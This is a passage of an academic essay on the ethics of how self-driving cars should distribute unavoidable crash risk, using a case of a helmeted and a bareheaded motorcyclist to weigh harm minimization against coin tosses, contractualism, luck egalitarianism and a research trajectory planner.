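Kauppinen concludes that a self-driving car should by default put more of the risk on its user than on outsiders. Suppose a well-maintained car goes out of control and must either hit a woman sunbathing in a park or crash into a ravine with its user inside. The user should have known that using a car might lead to such a situation, and could have avoided it without unreasonable sacrifice. The sunbather took no comparable risk. The user is therefore slightly liable and the sunbather is not liable at all, so the car should go into the ravine.

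Many philosophers think morality lets people favor their own survival to some extent, so a human driver might be allowed to let the car continue toward the sunbather. Kauppinen leaves this question open, but points out that the programmer is not in the car and so lacks this excuse. He also thinks users should not be able to choose a setting that always saves them. A driver at the edge of the ravine would have to accept almost certain death to spare a stranger, while a user who goes without that setting lowers their chance of survival only very slightly. Because the user's liability is slight, he suggests that the car might randomize, with perhaps a four-fifths chance of endangering the user and a one-fifth chance of endangering the sunbather.

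Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin object that a user whose car crashes did only what other users do and was unlucky. Kauppinen replies that bad luck may clear the user of blame without making it fair for the sunbather to bear the harm. That seems right if we compare only the user and the sunbather, but it doesn't explain why one user should die for a risk that millions of users take.

Kauppinen also concludes that machines judge liability poorly. In the last second before the crash, the students and the marathon runners would each look like three men jumping over a barrier. He thinks that people, though fallible, are fairly good at telling recklessness from an honest mistake, and that cars are not. Automation would save many lives, but it "would not necessarily save the right lives". Someone who thinks that no benefit can justify violating a person's rights would have to keep self-driving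 cars off the road until they judged liability about as well as people do. Kauppinen prefers a compromise, such as accepting some injustice for safety, or having people drive where collisions with pedestrians are likely, even if total accidents rise.

His evidence for this dates from 2018, when test cars still had trouble with traffic lights and stop signs, so it is a poor guide to what current software can perceive. Better perception would solve only part of the problem, though. Ricky infers that the students are reckless from their appearance and the time of year. One driver may be forgiven for such a guess, but in a fleet it becomes a policy of steering toward people who look like students. The deciding fact may also be out of sight, like the misleading sign around the corner. *Justice and the Grey Box of Responsibility* warns that the response to an act can be unjust even if the act meets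 all of society's conditions for responsibility, because those conditions may be insufficient. Engineers can add a term for responsibility to a planning algorithm, but its value depends on evidence that a car often lacks. The rule about users is much easier to program, because the car can detect who is inside it.

### The rider without a helmet

This theory doesn't directly protect the helmeted motorcyclist. A person is liable only if they created the situation in which someone must bear a risk, and the bareheaded rider didn't. The car would still have had to hit one of the two riders if both had worn helmets, whereas there would have been no emergency if the students had walked home. Riding without a helmet mainly makes the rider more vulnerable to dangers that have other causes.

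Both motorcyclists also chose to ride, so any slight liability from using the road applies equally to both. If the car could put the risk on its own occupant, Kauppinen's default would favor that, which fits the common reaction to the truck version of the case. If the car must hit one of the two riders, neither is more liable, so his principle of minimizing relevant harms applies and the car hits the helmeted rider.

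Going bareheaded does endanger someone else once cars minimize harm. If both riders wore helmets, the car would have no reason to prefer either, and a coin toss would give each a 0.15 risk of death. If one leaves the helmet at home, the other's risk doubles to 0.30. But crashes with exactly two possible victims are so rare that this added risk is probably negligible, like the risk the sunbather takes by lying near a road. It would also be circular for a designer to cite this danger as a reason to hit the bareheaded rider, since the danger arises only from the designer's choice of the minimizing rule.

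Luck egalitarianism supports the helmeted rider's case more strongly, because it applies to any disadvantage that results from choice, not only to dangers to others. If the car tosses a coin, the helmeted rider's risk of death is 0.15 and the bareheaded rider's is 0.25. The bareheaded rider would have faced 0.15 with a helmet on, and the other 0.10 comes from not wearing one. The two riders therefore share the risk from the emergency equally, and the bareheaded rider alone bears the added risk of having no helmet. That 0.10 is also the number of extra expected deaths from tossing a coin instead of minimizing harm. A luck egalitarian can accept those deaths as the result of a choice that the helmeted rider had no part in.

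Refusing to penalize careful riders is different from punishing careless ones. A car that always hit the bareheaded rider would raise that rider's risk to 0.50, double what a coin toss imposes, and would exempt the helmeted rider from the risk of an emergency that neither created. A programmer can avoid penalizing care simply by having the software estimate both riders' risks as if both wore helmets. The estimates would then tie at 0.30, and the car would toss a coin. If the choice were between one helmeted rider and two bareheaded ones, the software would compare 0.30 with a combined 0.60 and hit the helmeted rider. It would do so because one person is fewer than two, and it would have hit that rider even without the helmet.

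The same reasoning treats wearing a helmet differently from being naturally robust. Suppose both riders wear helmets, but one is frail and would die with probability 0.5 if hit, while the other would die with probability 0.3. The frail rider didn't choose to be frail, so a luck egalitarian has no reason to discount any of the 0.5. The car is therefore permitted to hit the robust rider, whose lower risk doesn't come from a precaution that the frail rider could have taken. Software built on this view would have to detect both how vulnerable people are and why, which is easy when the difference is a helmet and hard when it is a weak heart.

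### Anderson's objection

Elizabeth Anderson named luck egalitarianism in *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999), in which she attacked it. One of her main complaints was that it abandons people whose misfortunes are their own fault. She argued that, on a strict version of the view, paramedics could justly leave an uninsured driver to die at the roadside if they learned that the driver had caused the crash by making an illegal turn. The economist Marc Fleurbaey had earlier made a similar point with the example of Bert, who rides a motorcycle without a helmet or insurance, crashes and needs expensive surgery. Anderson thought that a society of equals owes all its members, including those who have been foolish, the means to live as equals. She also objected that officials would have to make intrusive judgments about people's conduct.

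Some luck egalitarians reply that fairness is only part of morality. Shlomi Segall argues that they can deny that fairness entitles Bert to surgery and still hold that others should pay for it out of solidarity. This saves Bert's life, but it relies on a value from outside luck egalitarianism. Others reply from within the theory. If two people ride without helmets on the same road and only one crashes, they made the same choice, so the difference between them is luck. A consistent luck egalitarian could then spread the cost of such injuries over everyone who rides without a helmet, perhaps through a tax that would pay for Bert's treatment. This works for medical bills but not in the moment of the crash, because a death can't be divided among people.

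The objection is strongest when helping imprudent people hurts nobody else. The paramedics can save the driver without killing anyone, but a car can spare the bareheaded rider only by hitting the helmeted one. A rule for unavoidable harm also leaves open how to treat people afterwards, including whether a hospital may consider patients' past conduct. Someone who thinks Ricky should hit the students can still want the ambulance to take the worst injured of them first.

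Anderson's argument counts heavily against always hitting the bareheaded rider, because that rule treats riders without helmets as having forfeited protection from a danger they did nothing to create. It counts much less against the coin toss, which gives both riders the same chance of escape. Her worry about intrusive judgments also favors the coin toss. A rider may lack a helmet because a thief took it that morning, or because the rider is a Sikh who wears a turban. Software that punished bareheaded riders would have to check for such reasons or risk injustice, a problem the coin toss avoids by ignoring helmets.

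### When other people do not do their share

Cooperative parties can have a complaint even when nobody has endangered them. When they do their part of a common task and others don't, a rule that minimizes total harm gives them the others' part as well. Philosophers call this situation partial compliance. Miller (2013), in *Taking up the slack?*, gives rescues, fishing quotas and national targets for greenhouse gas emissions as examples. Refugee protection is another. Stemplowska (2019), in *Coercing Compliers to Do More Than One's Fair Share*, cites United Nations figures that developing regions hosted 85 percent of the world's refugees, and says that states on the whole try to avoid hosting them.

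Murphy (2000), in *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory*, argues that the real problem with utilitarianism is that its demands are unfair to people who comply when others don't, rather than how much it demands. A utilitarian has to do their own share and then as much of everyone else's as would still do good. In Murphy's alternative, the duty to help belongs to everyone who could help, and each person owes only a fair share of it, so a complier's burden must not grow because others fail to comply.

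Miller reaches a similar conclusion about justice for a different reason. As Kugelberg and Stemplowska explain in *Partial Compliance Theory*, if a fallen tree stops some rescuers from reaching the victims, nobody is responsible for the shortfall. But rescuers who walk away are moral agents who remain responsible for what they failed to do, so Miller thinks it would be wrong to transfer their burden to those who stayed. He accepts that compliers have a humanitarian obligation to do more, but thinks nobody may enforce it.

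Kugelberg and Stemplowska object that people don't normally refuse to help the victims of a crime just because the criminal is responsible for them. Stemplowska adds that no decent person thinks bystanders could owe help to children orphaned by natural causes but not to children orphaned by murder. If wrongdoing can create a duty to help, it is hard to see why it could never make an existing duty more demanding.

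### Ten rescuers, five of whom leave

Suppose ten children are drowning in a pond and ten adults are on the shore, a case Kugelberg and Stemplowska adapt from the philosopher Peter Singer. Each adult's fair share is to save one child. Five adults walk away. The other five could save all ten children, two each, with little sacrifice.

Under Murphy's principle, each of the five still owes only one rescue, so five children could drown even though everyone who stayed had done their duty. Commentators disagree about whether Murphy accepts this result. Horton (2011), in *Fairness and Fair Shares*, reads him as accepting it even when one of two passers-by refuses to save one of two children. Kugelberg and Stemplowska read him as allowing that the principle may not apply to some special emergencies, though it would apply to repeated ones. The disagreement matters less for an allocation rule, because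 such a rule deals with repeated emergencies.

Calculating fair shares under the principle also requires choosing when to count the adults. If one arrives at 10:05 and another twenty seconds later, any choice looks arbitrary. Fixed shares also lead to strange results when the need shrinks. Suppose one adult saves all ten children without effort. If what the others owe doesn't depend on what anyone else does, each of them still has a duty to save a child, though no child is left in the water. The natural reply is that their duties have lapsed because nobody can fulfill them any longer. But Stemplowska argues that this makes duties depend on what remains to be done, and that if they can shrink when someone does more, there is no reason why they should never grow when someone does less.

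She concludes that the five must save two children each, and that others may force them to. She argues that when the need is dire, the only excuse is that the burden is unreasonable in itself. If a second rescue would be reasonable had a tree blocked the path, it is still reasonable when somebody has left. She limits this argument to dire need, and doubts that academics must mark a shirking colleague's exams or that parents must do extra tidying after a school event because others didn't help.

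Anja Karnein also defends a duty to take up the slack. Finley (2023), in *Slack Taking and Burden Dumping*, reports her view that the unfairness counts against those who left, for example in deciding what compensation they owe, and doesn't weigh against the duty at all. The drowning child has no part in the dispute among the adults. Horton takes a middle position, in which the unfairness does weigh against the second rescue, and more heavily as the burden on the rescuer grows. A child's life easily outweighs the unfairness when the burden is small, but if the burden is large enough, the unfairness could decide the matter even when the benefit to others is still great.

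| View | What each remaining adult must do | Where the unfairness counts |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | Save two children | Nowhere, except through its effects |
| Murphy | Save one | It caps what a complier owes |
| Miller | Save one as a matter of justice and a second out of humanity | It rules out forcing anyone to save the second |
| Horton | Save two if the cost is small | It weighs against the second rescue, and more so as the cost rises |
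| Karnein | Save two | Only against those who left |
| Stemplowska | Save two, under compulsion if necessary | It gives the rescuer a claim to compensation |

Murphy argues that the utilitarian requirement is not unfair in the standard sense, since all ten adults face the same demand to do whatever remains to be done. Horton answers with a prison warden who promises a prisoner extra rations for a month of extra work, then demands a second month. The warden can't defend himself by saying that he cheats all the prisoners equally. Horton is right, and his point applies to software. A manufacturer can't show that an allocation rule is fair merely by showing that the same code runs for everyone.

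Finley agrees that the five who stay are in an unfair position, but blames the people who left, not the principle that requires the others to continue. On this view, each person who leaves wrongs both the children and the rescuers who have to do the extra work. A puzzle arises when several people leave together. Suppose that six children are drowning and three swimmers can each save two easily and three at most. One swimmer saves three, while Smith and Jones save none. Jones can say that joining in would not have reduced the swimmer's burden, because with Smith still idle, Jones and the swimmer would each have had to save three. Smith can say the same. Finley answers that both are responsible, because each culpably ignored a reason to help and their failures together were enough to impose the extra burden. Without such an answer, a rescuer could claim compensation when one person shirked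 but not when several did.

In emergencies like the pond, the case for saving the second child is much stronger than the case for stopping at one. The rescuers' complaint is legitimate and may justify holding the absent adults responsible afterwards, but it is a poor reason to let a child drown.

### When a machine assigns the extra share

Suppose a coastguard has software that can steer ten privately owned boats by remote control. Ten people are in the water, but five owners have switched off the link, so the software sends each of the other five boats to pick up two people. The owners of those boats bear double the fuel, wear and risk without having been asked.

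An adult at the pond who thinks that one rescue is enough can walk away, but the software stops these owners from doing so. This matters most on Miller's view, because he regards the obligation as unenforceable. On Stemplowska's view the software may enforce it, since lives are at stake, but who is behind the software affects what the owners are owed. She describes a state that shirks its duty to refugees and forces a complying state to take in more. For the refugees' sake, the complying state must not resist, but it has two claims to compensation, one for taking the extra share and another for being forced to by the shirker. If the owners who switched off their boats also ran the coastguard, they would owe the others compensation on both counts.

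In Stemplowska's example, the shirking state never needs to force the other state, because it could do its own part instead. Similarly, a system that controls all ten boats never needs to double anyone's load. If the coastguard can override the switch, it should do so first and assign extra rescues only to cover for the boats it can't control.

A central assigner has one clear advantage, which is that it can settle who is responsible for helping. Miller (2007), in *The Responsibility to Protect Human Rights*, cites studies in which people were less likely to help someone who had collapsed if more bystanders were present, partly because nobody in particular was responsible. A police officer can solve this problem by giving each bystander a task, but only if enough of them recognize the officer's authority. Software that steers the boats itself doesn't need anyone's recognition, which makes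 it faster but also removes a safeguard. Bystanders who saw an officer give all the work to the same two people could refuse.

Software that learns from experience can also hide the unfairness. Finley distinguishes two senses of expecting something of people. We expect them to do their fair share, meaning that they ought to, and we expect them to do whatever they are willing to do, meaning that we predict they will. A rescuer needs the prediction to know how much work is left and the requirement to know who is at fault. A dispatch program trained only to save lives quickly needs only the prediction. After a few emergencies, it might stop calling the five unreliable owners and plan from the start for five boats with two people each. Its records would then show nobody shirking, and a double share would look normal.

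The coastguard could prevent this by recording each owner's fair share beside the actual assignment. After twelve such emergencies, every owner's fair share is twelve rescues. The reliable owners have done twenty-four each and the others none, so each unreliable owner owes the cost of twelve rescues. The choice of starting time also becomes less of a problem, because the software can set the shares when the alarm comes in, revise the assignments as boats drop out, and use the original shares for the bill.

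Such a record doesn't justify every extra burden. Stemplowska's argument depends on dire need, and many of the burdens that machines assign are small, such as the delay to patient drivers when a self-driving car lets someone cut in. No one would be left in dire need if the car didn't yield, so its programmers can't appeal to a duty to take up the slack.

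## The case for sharing risk instead of choosing a target

One can also defend the coin toss without asking how either rider behaved. On this view, each rider has a separate claim not to be put in danger, and whoever programs the car must be able to justify the danger to each of them.

### A right not to be put at risk

The Swedish philosopher Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, starts from a prima facie right not to be exposed to risk by other people's actions, meaning a right that holds unless something overrides it. It can't be absolute, because anyone who drives through a town slightly endangers everyone there. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, notes that many philosophers accept such a right but run into notorious puzzles when they try to spell it out. Hansson's approach is to ask what overrides the right, and he reaches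 his answer by revising a simple rule four times:

1. Nobody may expose a person to a risk unless a greater benefit outweighs it. This would let a factory endanger its neighbors for the sake of customers elsewhere.
2. The greater benefit must go to the person at risk. Now anyone who gains nothing from a stranger's driving could forbid it.
3. Alternatively, the risk may be part of a system in which several people face the same risk and the person gains overall. Drivers may then endanger each other, but people still can't trade different kinds of risk, such as the pollution from two different factories.
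4. The risk must be part of a social system of risk-taking that works to the person's advantage. This permits such trades. It also permits a society in which one class does all the dangerous work and is barely better off than it would be outside society.
5. The system must also be equitable, so that the person gets a fair share of its advantages.

In standard risk analysis, a risk is acceptable if the total benefits outweigh the total risks. Hansson's fifth rule requires a justification for exposing each person to the risk, not just for the risk in general.

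To apply this to the motorcyclists, suppose that human drivers in some region cause 100 of these two-rider crashes a year and hit each rider equally often. Self-driving cars then replace those drivers and cause 40 a year.

| Who is driving | Deaths of helmeted riders | Deaths of bareheaded riders |
|---|---|---|
| Human drivers, 100 crashes | 15 | 25 |
| Cars that minimize harm, 40 crashes | 12 | 0 |
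| Cars that toss a coin, 40 crashes | 6 | 10 |

The minimizing cars satisfy the fourth rule, because even helmeted riders are safer than before. They probably fail the fifth, because only 3 of the 28 lives they save each year are those of helmeted riders. If crashes had fallen only to 60, the cars would kill 18 helmeted riders and fail the fourth rule as well.

Whether risk is shared fairly can depend on what counts as the system. Morgan-Knapp (2015), in *Nonconsequentialist Precaution*, discusses a later version of Hansson's principle that applies to whole sectors, such as transportation, and asks why anyone should judge transportation as a whole instead of road traffic alone. A manufacturer could use the wider scope to argue that helmeted riders get their fair share on the days when they walk. Morgan-Knapp also objects that a test for unjust risks explains little if it relies on an undefined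 idea of justice. This objection weakens the case against harm-minimizing cars, which rests on the word "equitable". A utilitarian could reply that a system is equitable if it gives every death equal weight.

Hansson is willing to accept many more deaths to be fair to one person. In one example, gas is leaking in a chemical factory. A manager can send in the only competent repairman, who would have a 0.9 risk of dying in an explosion, or release the gas and expose each of 10,000 neighbors to a 0.001 risk. Releasing the gas causes ten deaths on average instead of 0.9. Hansson thinks a rational manager might still release it, to avoid treating the repairman unfairly. Few of the neighbors' families would agree. Fairness adds far fewer deaths in the motorcyclist case, where the coin toss causes an average of 0.1 more.

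### Judging a policy before or after the harm

Contractualists also ask whether a policy can be justified to each person. Scanlon's version doesn't allow adding up different people's complaints. It compares the strongest individual complaint against each policy, and the right policy is the one where that complaint is weakest. When harm is uncertain, a person's complaint can be measured ex ante, as the possible harm discounted by its probability, or ex post, as the full harm to whoever suffers it. Scanlon originally took the ex post view, and Johann Frick developed the main ex ante alternative. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger, 2018) reports that Scanlon has since changed his position and credited Frick.

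In Frick's main example, a virus will kill a million children unless a government produces one of three vaccines. The first saves every child but leaves each with a paralyzed leg. The second gives each child a 99.9 percent chance of full protection and a 0.1 percent chance of none. The third fully protects 999,000 children but does not protect the other 1,000, whom doctors can already identify by their genes.

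Judged ex post, the government should choose the first vaccine over either of the others. Some child will almost certainly die under the second, and that child's complaint is stronger than a complaint about a paralyzed leg. Judged ex ante, the second vaccine is best, because each child's complaint against it is only a thousandth as strong as a complaint against certain death. Frick argues that a guardian who cared only about one child would choose the second vaccine. If life with a paralyzed leg is worth 8 on a scale from 0 to 10, the child's expected value is 8 with the first vaccine and 9.99 with the second. The same is true for every child. This argument doesn't support the third vaccine, because no guardian of a child doomed under it would choose it.

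A helmet works somewhat like the genes in this example, because it shows in advance who will bear the burden. Riders who always wear one can complain that minimizing gives them a 0.30 risk of death. The strongest complaint against the coin toss comes from the bareheaded rider, whose risk is 0.25. Ex ante contractualism therefore favors the coin toss. If everyone wore a helmet on half of their trips, nobody could be identified in advance as the one who bears the burden, and the ex ante view would favor minimizing because it would give everyone a lower average risk.

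The ex post view supports minimizing in both situations. Over a thousand crashes, somebody will die under either policy, so the strongest complaint against each comes from someone who dies. Scanlon lets numbers break such ties, which favors the minimizing policy, with 300 deaths rather than 400. A contractualist objection to the minimizing car therefore requires the ex ante view.

Rüger illustrates an awkward feature of that version with a villain who holds 26 hostages in glass boxes. You must let him shoot either at one weak box of ordinary glass, killing the person inside, or at 25 boxes of heavy glass, permanently disfiguring the people inside. If you can see that Zeta is in the weak box, contractualists of both kinds think you should save her. But suppose the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is where. If disfigurement lowers a life from 10 to 9.5, each hostage's expected well-being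 is 9.62 if the villain shoots at the weak box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others. On the ex ante view, you should now let the person in the weak box die. Rüger sees no reason why being unable to see into the boxes should make this difference.

A manufacturer might try to exploit this by never finding out which riders habitually wear helmets. Frick accepts ignorance as an excuse in a case where a test to identify the victims would be very expensive. But riders know their own habits, so this information is nearly free and the excuse would fail.

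Scanlon originally worried that the ex ante view could justify dreadful rules. *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* (Suikkanen 2019) gives the example of a rule that allows a few people to be chosen at random for painful medical experiments against their will. Before the selection, everybody might expect to gain from this rule. Frick responds with a "decomposition test", which requires each voluntary step to be justifiable to everyone at the time it happens. The experiment itself fails this test because the unwilling subject can object when it happens.

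The test also weakens the argument for minimizing harm in the case where everybody wears a helmet half of the time. Once the car has detected a rider's helmet, that rider faces a risk of 0.30 if the car goes ahead, not the average of 0.15. The car could instead toss a coin and impose a risk of at most 0.25 on anyone. So even someone who wears a helmet only half of the time can object at that stage.

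*Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012) describes the choice between the two views as a dilemma, since ex post objections would make most public policy hard to justify, while a fully ex ante theory may end up recommending the same things as cost-benefit analysis. In it, Suikkanen tries to combine the two by judging policies ex post but letting people complain about the risks they lived under as well as the harm they suffered. A helmeted rider killed by a minimizing car could then complain about both the death and the 0.30 risk, while a bareheaded rider who dies after a coin toss could complain about the death and a 0.25 risk. Suikkanen's view therefore seems to favor the coin toss by a small margin.

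Morgan-Knapp proposes that regulators let a useful but risky activity continue on condition that those who impose the risk share enough of the benefits that nobody can expect to lose on balance. The Amish, for instance, don't fly but face a tiny risk from falling planes, and a tax on air travel could help pay for their schools. Manufacturers might subsidize insurance for riders who always wear helmets. The riders would have to receive this benefit before any crash, because compensation is worth nothing to someone who has died instantly.

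### Targeting and discrimination across a fleet

In a chapter of *Autonomes Fahren* (2015), a German collection on self-driving, Lin objects that programming a car to prefer a collision with one kind of object "very much resembles a targeting algorithm". He had earlier compared such programs to the software in military weapons. The targets would be drivers of large or safe vehicles, who have done nothing wrong and may have needed room for a big family.

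Liu gives three reasons to doubt the comparison. Someone who targets a person aims at a victim identified beforehand, whereas a crashing car has little time and doesn't need to aim at anyone in particular. A military planner can choose a target in advance and largely out of context, but the circumstances of a crash limit what the car can do. Finally, the programmer makes some outcomes more likely but doesn't determine who gets hurt.

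These are good reasons not to call the programmer an assassin, but they don't remove Liu's own objection that a choice defensible in one crash can become discrimination when a whole fleet repeats it. A driver who swerved toward an elderly woman instead of a child might justify it, but on Liu's view the same preference in every car would discriminate by age and sex.

Liu illustrates where such preferences might lead with an imaginary "immunity device", a transmitter that makes self-driving cars avoid whoever carries it. A manufacturer might first give it to a few people whom society especially wants to protect, such as Nobel laureates. Others would then demand their own, and since a car can't avoid everyone, the manufacturer would have to rank them. In the end, the car might target the lowest-ranked person within reach. A helmet has the opposite effect under a harm-minimizing rule, because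 it makes the car more likely to hit its wearer.

### Refusing to choose still distributes harm

If the car brakes in its lane and ignores who is there, it still follows an allocation rule, which puts the harm on whoever happens to be in front. Suppose that riders with helmets are in the car's path in 60 percent of these crashes, perhaps because careful riders keep to the slower lane. Over a thousand crashes, the car would kill 180 helmeted riders and 200 bareheaded ones. A programmer who knows these figures and keeps the rule has accepted that distribution of deaths, even if helmets appear nowhere in the code.

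Bareheaded riders also die more often than helmeted ones under the coin toss, making up 250 of the 400 deaths in a thousand crashes. Liu's objection therefore has to be about more than unequal death rates, or it would apply to the coin toss as well. It is stronger as an objection to how the minimizing car uses the helmet to decide whom to hit, since under the coin toss bareheaded riders die more often because they have less protection. This difference has some moral weight, but the coin toss results in a hundred more deaths per thousand crashes than minimizing does.

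### Two kinds of equal risk

"Sharing the risk equally" can mean giving both riders the same chance of being hit or the same chance of dying. The coin toss does the first. To do the second, the car has to hit the helmeted rider more often, since each collision is less likely to kill that rider. Let q be the probability that the car hits the helmeted rider. The two risks of death are equal when

$$0.30\,q = 0.50\,(1 - q)$$

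which gives q = 0.50 / 0.80 = 0.625. Each rider then has a 0.1875 risk of death.

| What the car does | Chance of hitting the helmeted rider | Helmeted rider's risk of death | Bareheaded rider's risk of death | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equalizes the chance of being hit | 50% | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Equalizes the chance of death | 62.5% | 0.1875 | 0.1875 | 0.375 |
| Minimizes expected deaths | 100% | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |

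Equalizing the riders' chances of death looks like an attractive compromise. It saves 25 more lives per thousand crashes than the coin toss. It also makes the highest individual risk as low as possible, because changing the odds in either direction would raise one rider's risk above 0.1875. An ex ante contractualist who considers only the size of each person's risk should therefore prefer it to the coin toss. So should a supporter of maximin, if the car may choose among lotteries as well as among collisions.

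But equalizing the two riders' risk cancels the helmet's advantage, however good the helmet is. The car hits the helmet's wearer five times for every three times it hits the other rider, which exactly offsets the protection. With a better helmet that lowered the wearer's risk from 0.50 to 0.10, the car would hit the wearer 83 percent of the time, and the wearer would still be no safer than the other rider.

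The wearer does still gain something. If neither rider had a helmet, each would face a 0.25 risk under any of the three rules, assuming that a minimizing car breaks ties at random. When one of them puts a helmet on, what happens to the two risks depends on the rule:

- With the coin toss, the wearer's risk falls by 0.10 and the other rider's stays the same.
- With equal chances of death, both risks fall by 0.0625.
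- With minimizing, the wearer's risk rises by 0.05 and the other rider's falls by 0.25.

Under the coin toss, a rider who took a precaution keeps its whole benefit. Equalizing the chance of death gives half of that benefit to the other rider, who took no precaution, and minimizing harm gives the other rider more than all of it. The coin toss is therefore the better kind of equality when one rider has chosen protection that the other could also have chosen. If the difference comes from age or natural robustness, which neither rider chose, the case for equalizing the chance of death is much stronger.

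### Lotteries as a fair procedure

The best-known philosophical defense of tossing a coin is John Taurek's *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977). Taurek imagined having enough of a drug to save either one person who needs all of it or five who each need a fifth. He would toss a coin, giving each of the six an even chance. He thought nobody suffers the sum of several people's losses, so five deaths are not a greater loss to anyone than one death.

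Frances Kamm and Scanlon responded with an argument that avoids adding up losses. Suppose you can save either one person or two others. If you toss a coin, as you would if there were only one person on each side, the second member of the pair can complain that their presence made no difference. That complaint breaks the tie in favor of saving the two. Philosophers still dispute the argument. Rüger thinks it has defects but still finds it highly plausible that one should save the two.

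The dispute matters much more for a general rule than for a case with one rider on each side. If a car tossed a coin between one helmeted rider and five bareheaded ones riding together, it would cause 1.4 expected deaths, compared with 0.3 if it always hit the helmeted rider. Few people would accept this for the sake of an even chance. A more moderate approach is a weighted lottery, which gives people with more at stake a better chance of escape. The 62.5 percent rule is one such lottery. The bareheaded rider has a 50 percent chance of dying if hit and the helmeted rider 30 percent, and their chances of escaping the car are in the same ratio, 62.5 to 37.5.

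A lottery may also fail Frick's decomposition test. Suppose the coin selects the bareheaded rider. Steering toward that rider now imposes a 0.50 risk, when the car could still turn toward the other rider and impose a risk of only 0.30. Considered by itself, this last step is hard to justify to the bareheaded rider.

An argument of Rüger's might help defend the coin toss. He imagines two vaccines, each of which would fail to protect a different thousand children, whom nobody can identify beforehand. You choose one vaccine at random and then learn the names of the children it won't protect. Rüger argues that switching to the other vaccine would be an unnecessary "second lottery" that arbitrarily favored these children over the others. The car could keep to the result of its coin toss for the same reason. However, the two vaccines were equally good, whereas hitting the bareheaded rider is worse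 in expectation than hitting the helmeted one. Defenders of the coin toss have to say that a fair draw should stand even when one option is worse.

How the car generates the draw may also matter. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* argues for discounting complaints by objective risk, not by risk that only reflects what somebody doesn't know. Many programs produce "random" numbers by a fixed calculation from a starting value. If a car did this, the result might already be settled before the riders came into view, and on this account the rider it selected might never have had a real chance. Frick thinks the difference between the two kinds of risk doesn't matter morally. A manufacturer could avoid the question by using a physical source of randomness. Regulators would still need records of the draws, since they couldn't tell from a single crash whether the draws were fair.

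### Fair risk in mixed traffic

In *Autonomous Vehicles, Business Ethics, and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic*, the business ethicist Berkey considers the years when self-driving cars will share the road with human drivers. He proposes that manufacturers distribute risk as equally as possible among everyone motor vehicles might harm, unless there is a morally compelling reason not to. He argues mainly against manufacturers that program cars to protect their own occupants first.

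In his Cliffside Road case, a bus driver swerves out of the cliffside lane to avoid an animal. A self-driving car with one occupant comes around a sharp curve and meets the bus in its lane. If the car continues, the bus driver will almost certainly swerve back, with a 90 percent chance of going over the cliff and killing all 31 people on board. If the car drives into the cliff wall instead, its occupant has a 10 percent risk of death and, if they survive, a 50 percent risk of serious injury. The bus then has a 99 percent chance of continuing safely.

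Continuing would cause about 28 expected deaths, while hitting the wall would cause fewer than 0.5, even if everyone on the bus dies in the remaining 1 percent of cases. Hitting the wall also replaces a 0.9 risk of death for each person on the bus with a 0.1 risk for the occupant. The car should hit the wall under harm minimization, maximin and Berkey's principle, and only a car that put its occupant first would continue.

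Berkey's principle wouldn't protect the helmeted motorcyclist, though. He accepts unequal risks when they reduce total deaths and injuries, even if some people lose ex ante. Minimizing prevents a tenth of a death compared with the coin toss, which counts as a compelling reason to depart from equal risk. Berkey expects such conflicts to be uncommon, because people can't usually predict which position they will be in when a crash happens. He mentions drivers who regularly use a dangerous road in only one direction as an exception, and riders who always wear helmets are another.

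Berkey's argument also depends on who can afford the safer car. He expects self-driving cars to be luxury goods at first, so cars that put their occupants first would shift risk from richer people onto poorer ones who still drive ordinary cars. He therefore asks the safer and often richer occupant to accept more risk than a self-protecting car would impose. The occupant in Cliffside Road is the resilient party and, in fairness, should bear the burden.

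One might object that people who switch to self-driving cars should get some priority because they make the roads safer for everybody. Berkey would agree if everyone had roughly equal access to the cars, because drivers who kept their old cars would then be choosing to impose extra risk on others. But people who can't afford the safer car haven't made that choice. This reasoning gives only limited support for prioritizing the helmeted rider. Most riders can afford a helmet, but riding without one mainly endangers the rider, and Berkey's argument is about drivers who endanger other people.

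Manufacturers might also reply that buyers want cars that favor their occupants, and that without such cars everyone would lose the safety benefits of self-driving. Berkey accepts that a safer but unequal road would be better than no improvement, but he doubts that these are the only options, because manufacturers could persuade buyers that an impartial self-driving car is still much safer than driving themselves. He concludes that each firm has a duty not to be the first to sell cars that systematically favor their occupants. If one firm does so anyway, he thinks the others are probably permitted to follow, so a single defector could undo the arrangement unless a regulator enforced it.

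## What crash-planning software does and what the public accepts

The motorcyclist case assumes a car that can estimate what a collision would do to each rider and steer accordingly. Research software already does much of this, although it doesn't account for helmets. In *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022) present a planner that accounts for the risk to everyone near the car. They developed it at the Technical University of Munich and released the code.

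### How the planner chooses a path

The planner follows the same procedure in ordinary traffic and in an emergency:

1. It generates many candidate paths from the car's current position and estimates the risk that each path imposes on each road user.
2. It checks whether the car can physically drive each path, whether the path leads to a predicted collision, and whether its risk stays under a ceiling, the "maximum acceptable risk". A path that fails these checks remains available only if no better one exists.
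3. It gives each remaining path a cost. If some path is acceptable, the cost combines risk with comfort and progress toward the destination. If none is, only risk counts.
4. The car follows the cheapest path for one time step, and the planner starts again.

Risk here is expected harm, which is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would cause. The probability comes from a neural network that predicts where other road users will go and how uncertain each prediction is. Harm is the chance of a serious injury, from 0 to 1, estimated from US crash records. It doesn't account for property damage, age or sex. For each road user, the planner uses the highest risk along the path.

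Geisslinger (2024), in *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, illustrates the ceiling with a car behind a slow scooter on a rural road with heavy oncoming traffic. Without a ceiling, the car overtakes. With a ceiling of one in ten million it stays behind, although nobody wrote a rule about overtaking. A stricter ceiling doesn't always make driving safer. In a planner with no other risk terms, average risk was lowest with a ceiling of one in ten thousand, and it was about a fifth higher with a ceiling of one in a million. The ceiling also can't settle the motorcyclist case, where every path would probably exceed it. The car would then choose by the risk cost alone, which is

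$$J_{\text{risk}} = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M - \frac{w_B}{n} J_R$$

The weights w determine how much each term matters, and n is the number of road users. (The 2022 preprint misprints the last term by repeating J<sub>B</sub>, which the dissertation corrects.) The terms are as follows:

- J<sub>B</sub> is the average risk across all road users. Used alone, it amounts to harm minimization.
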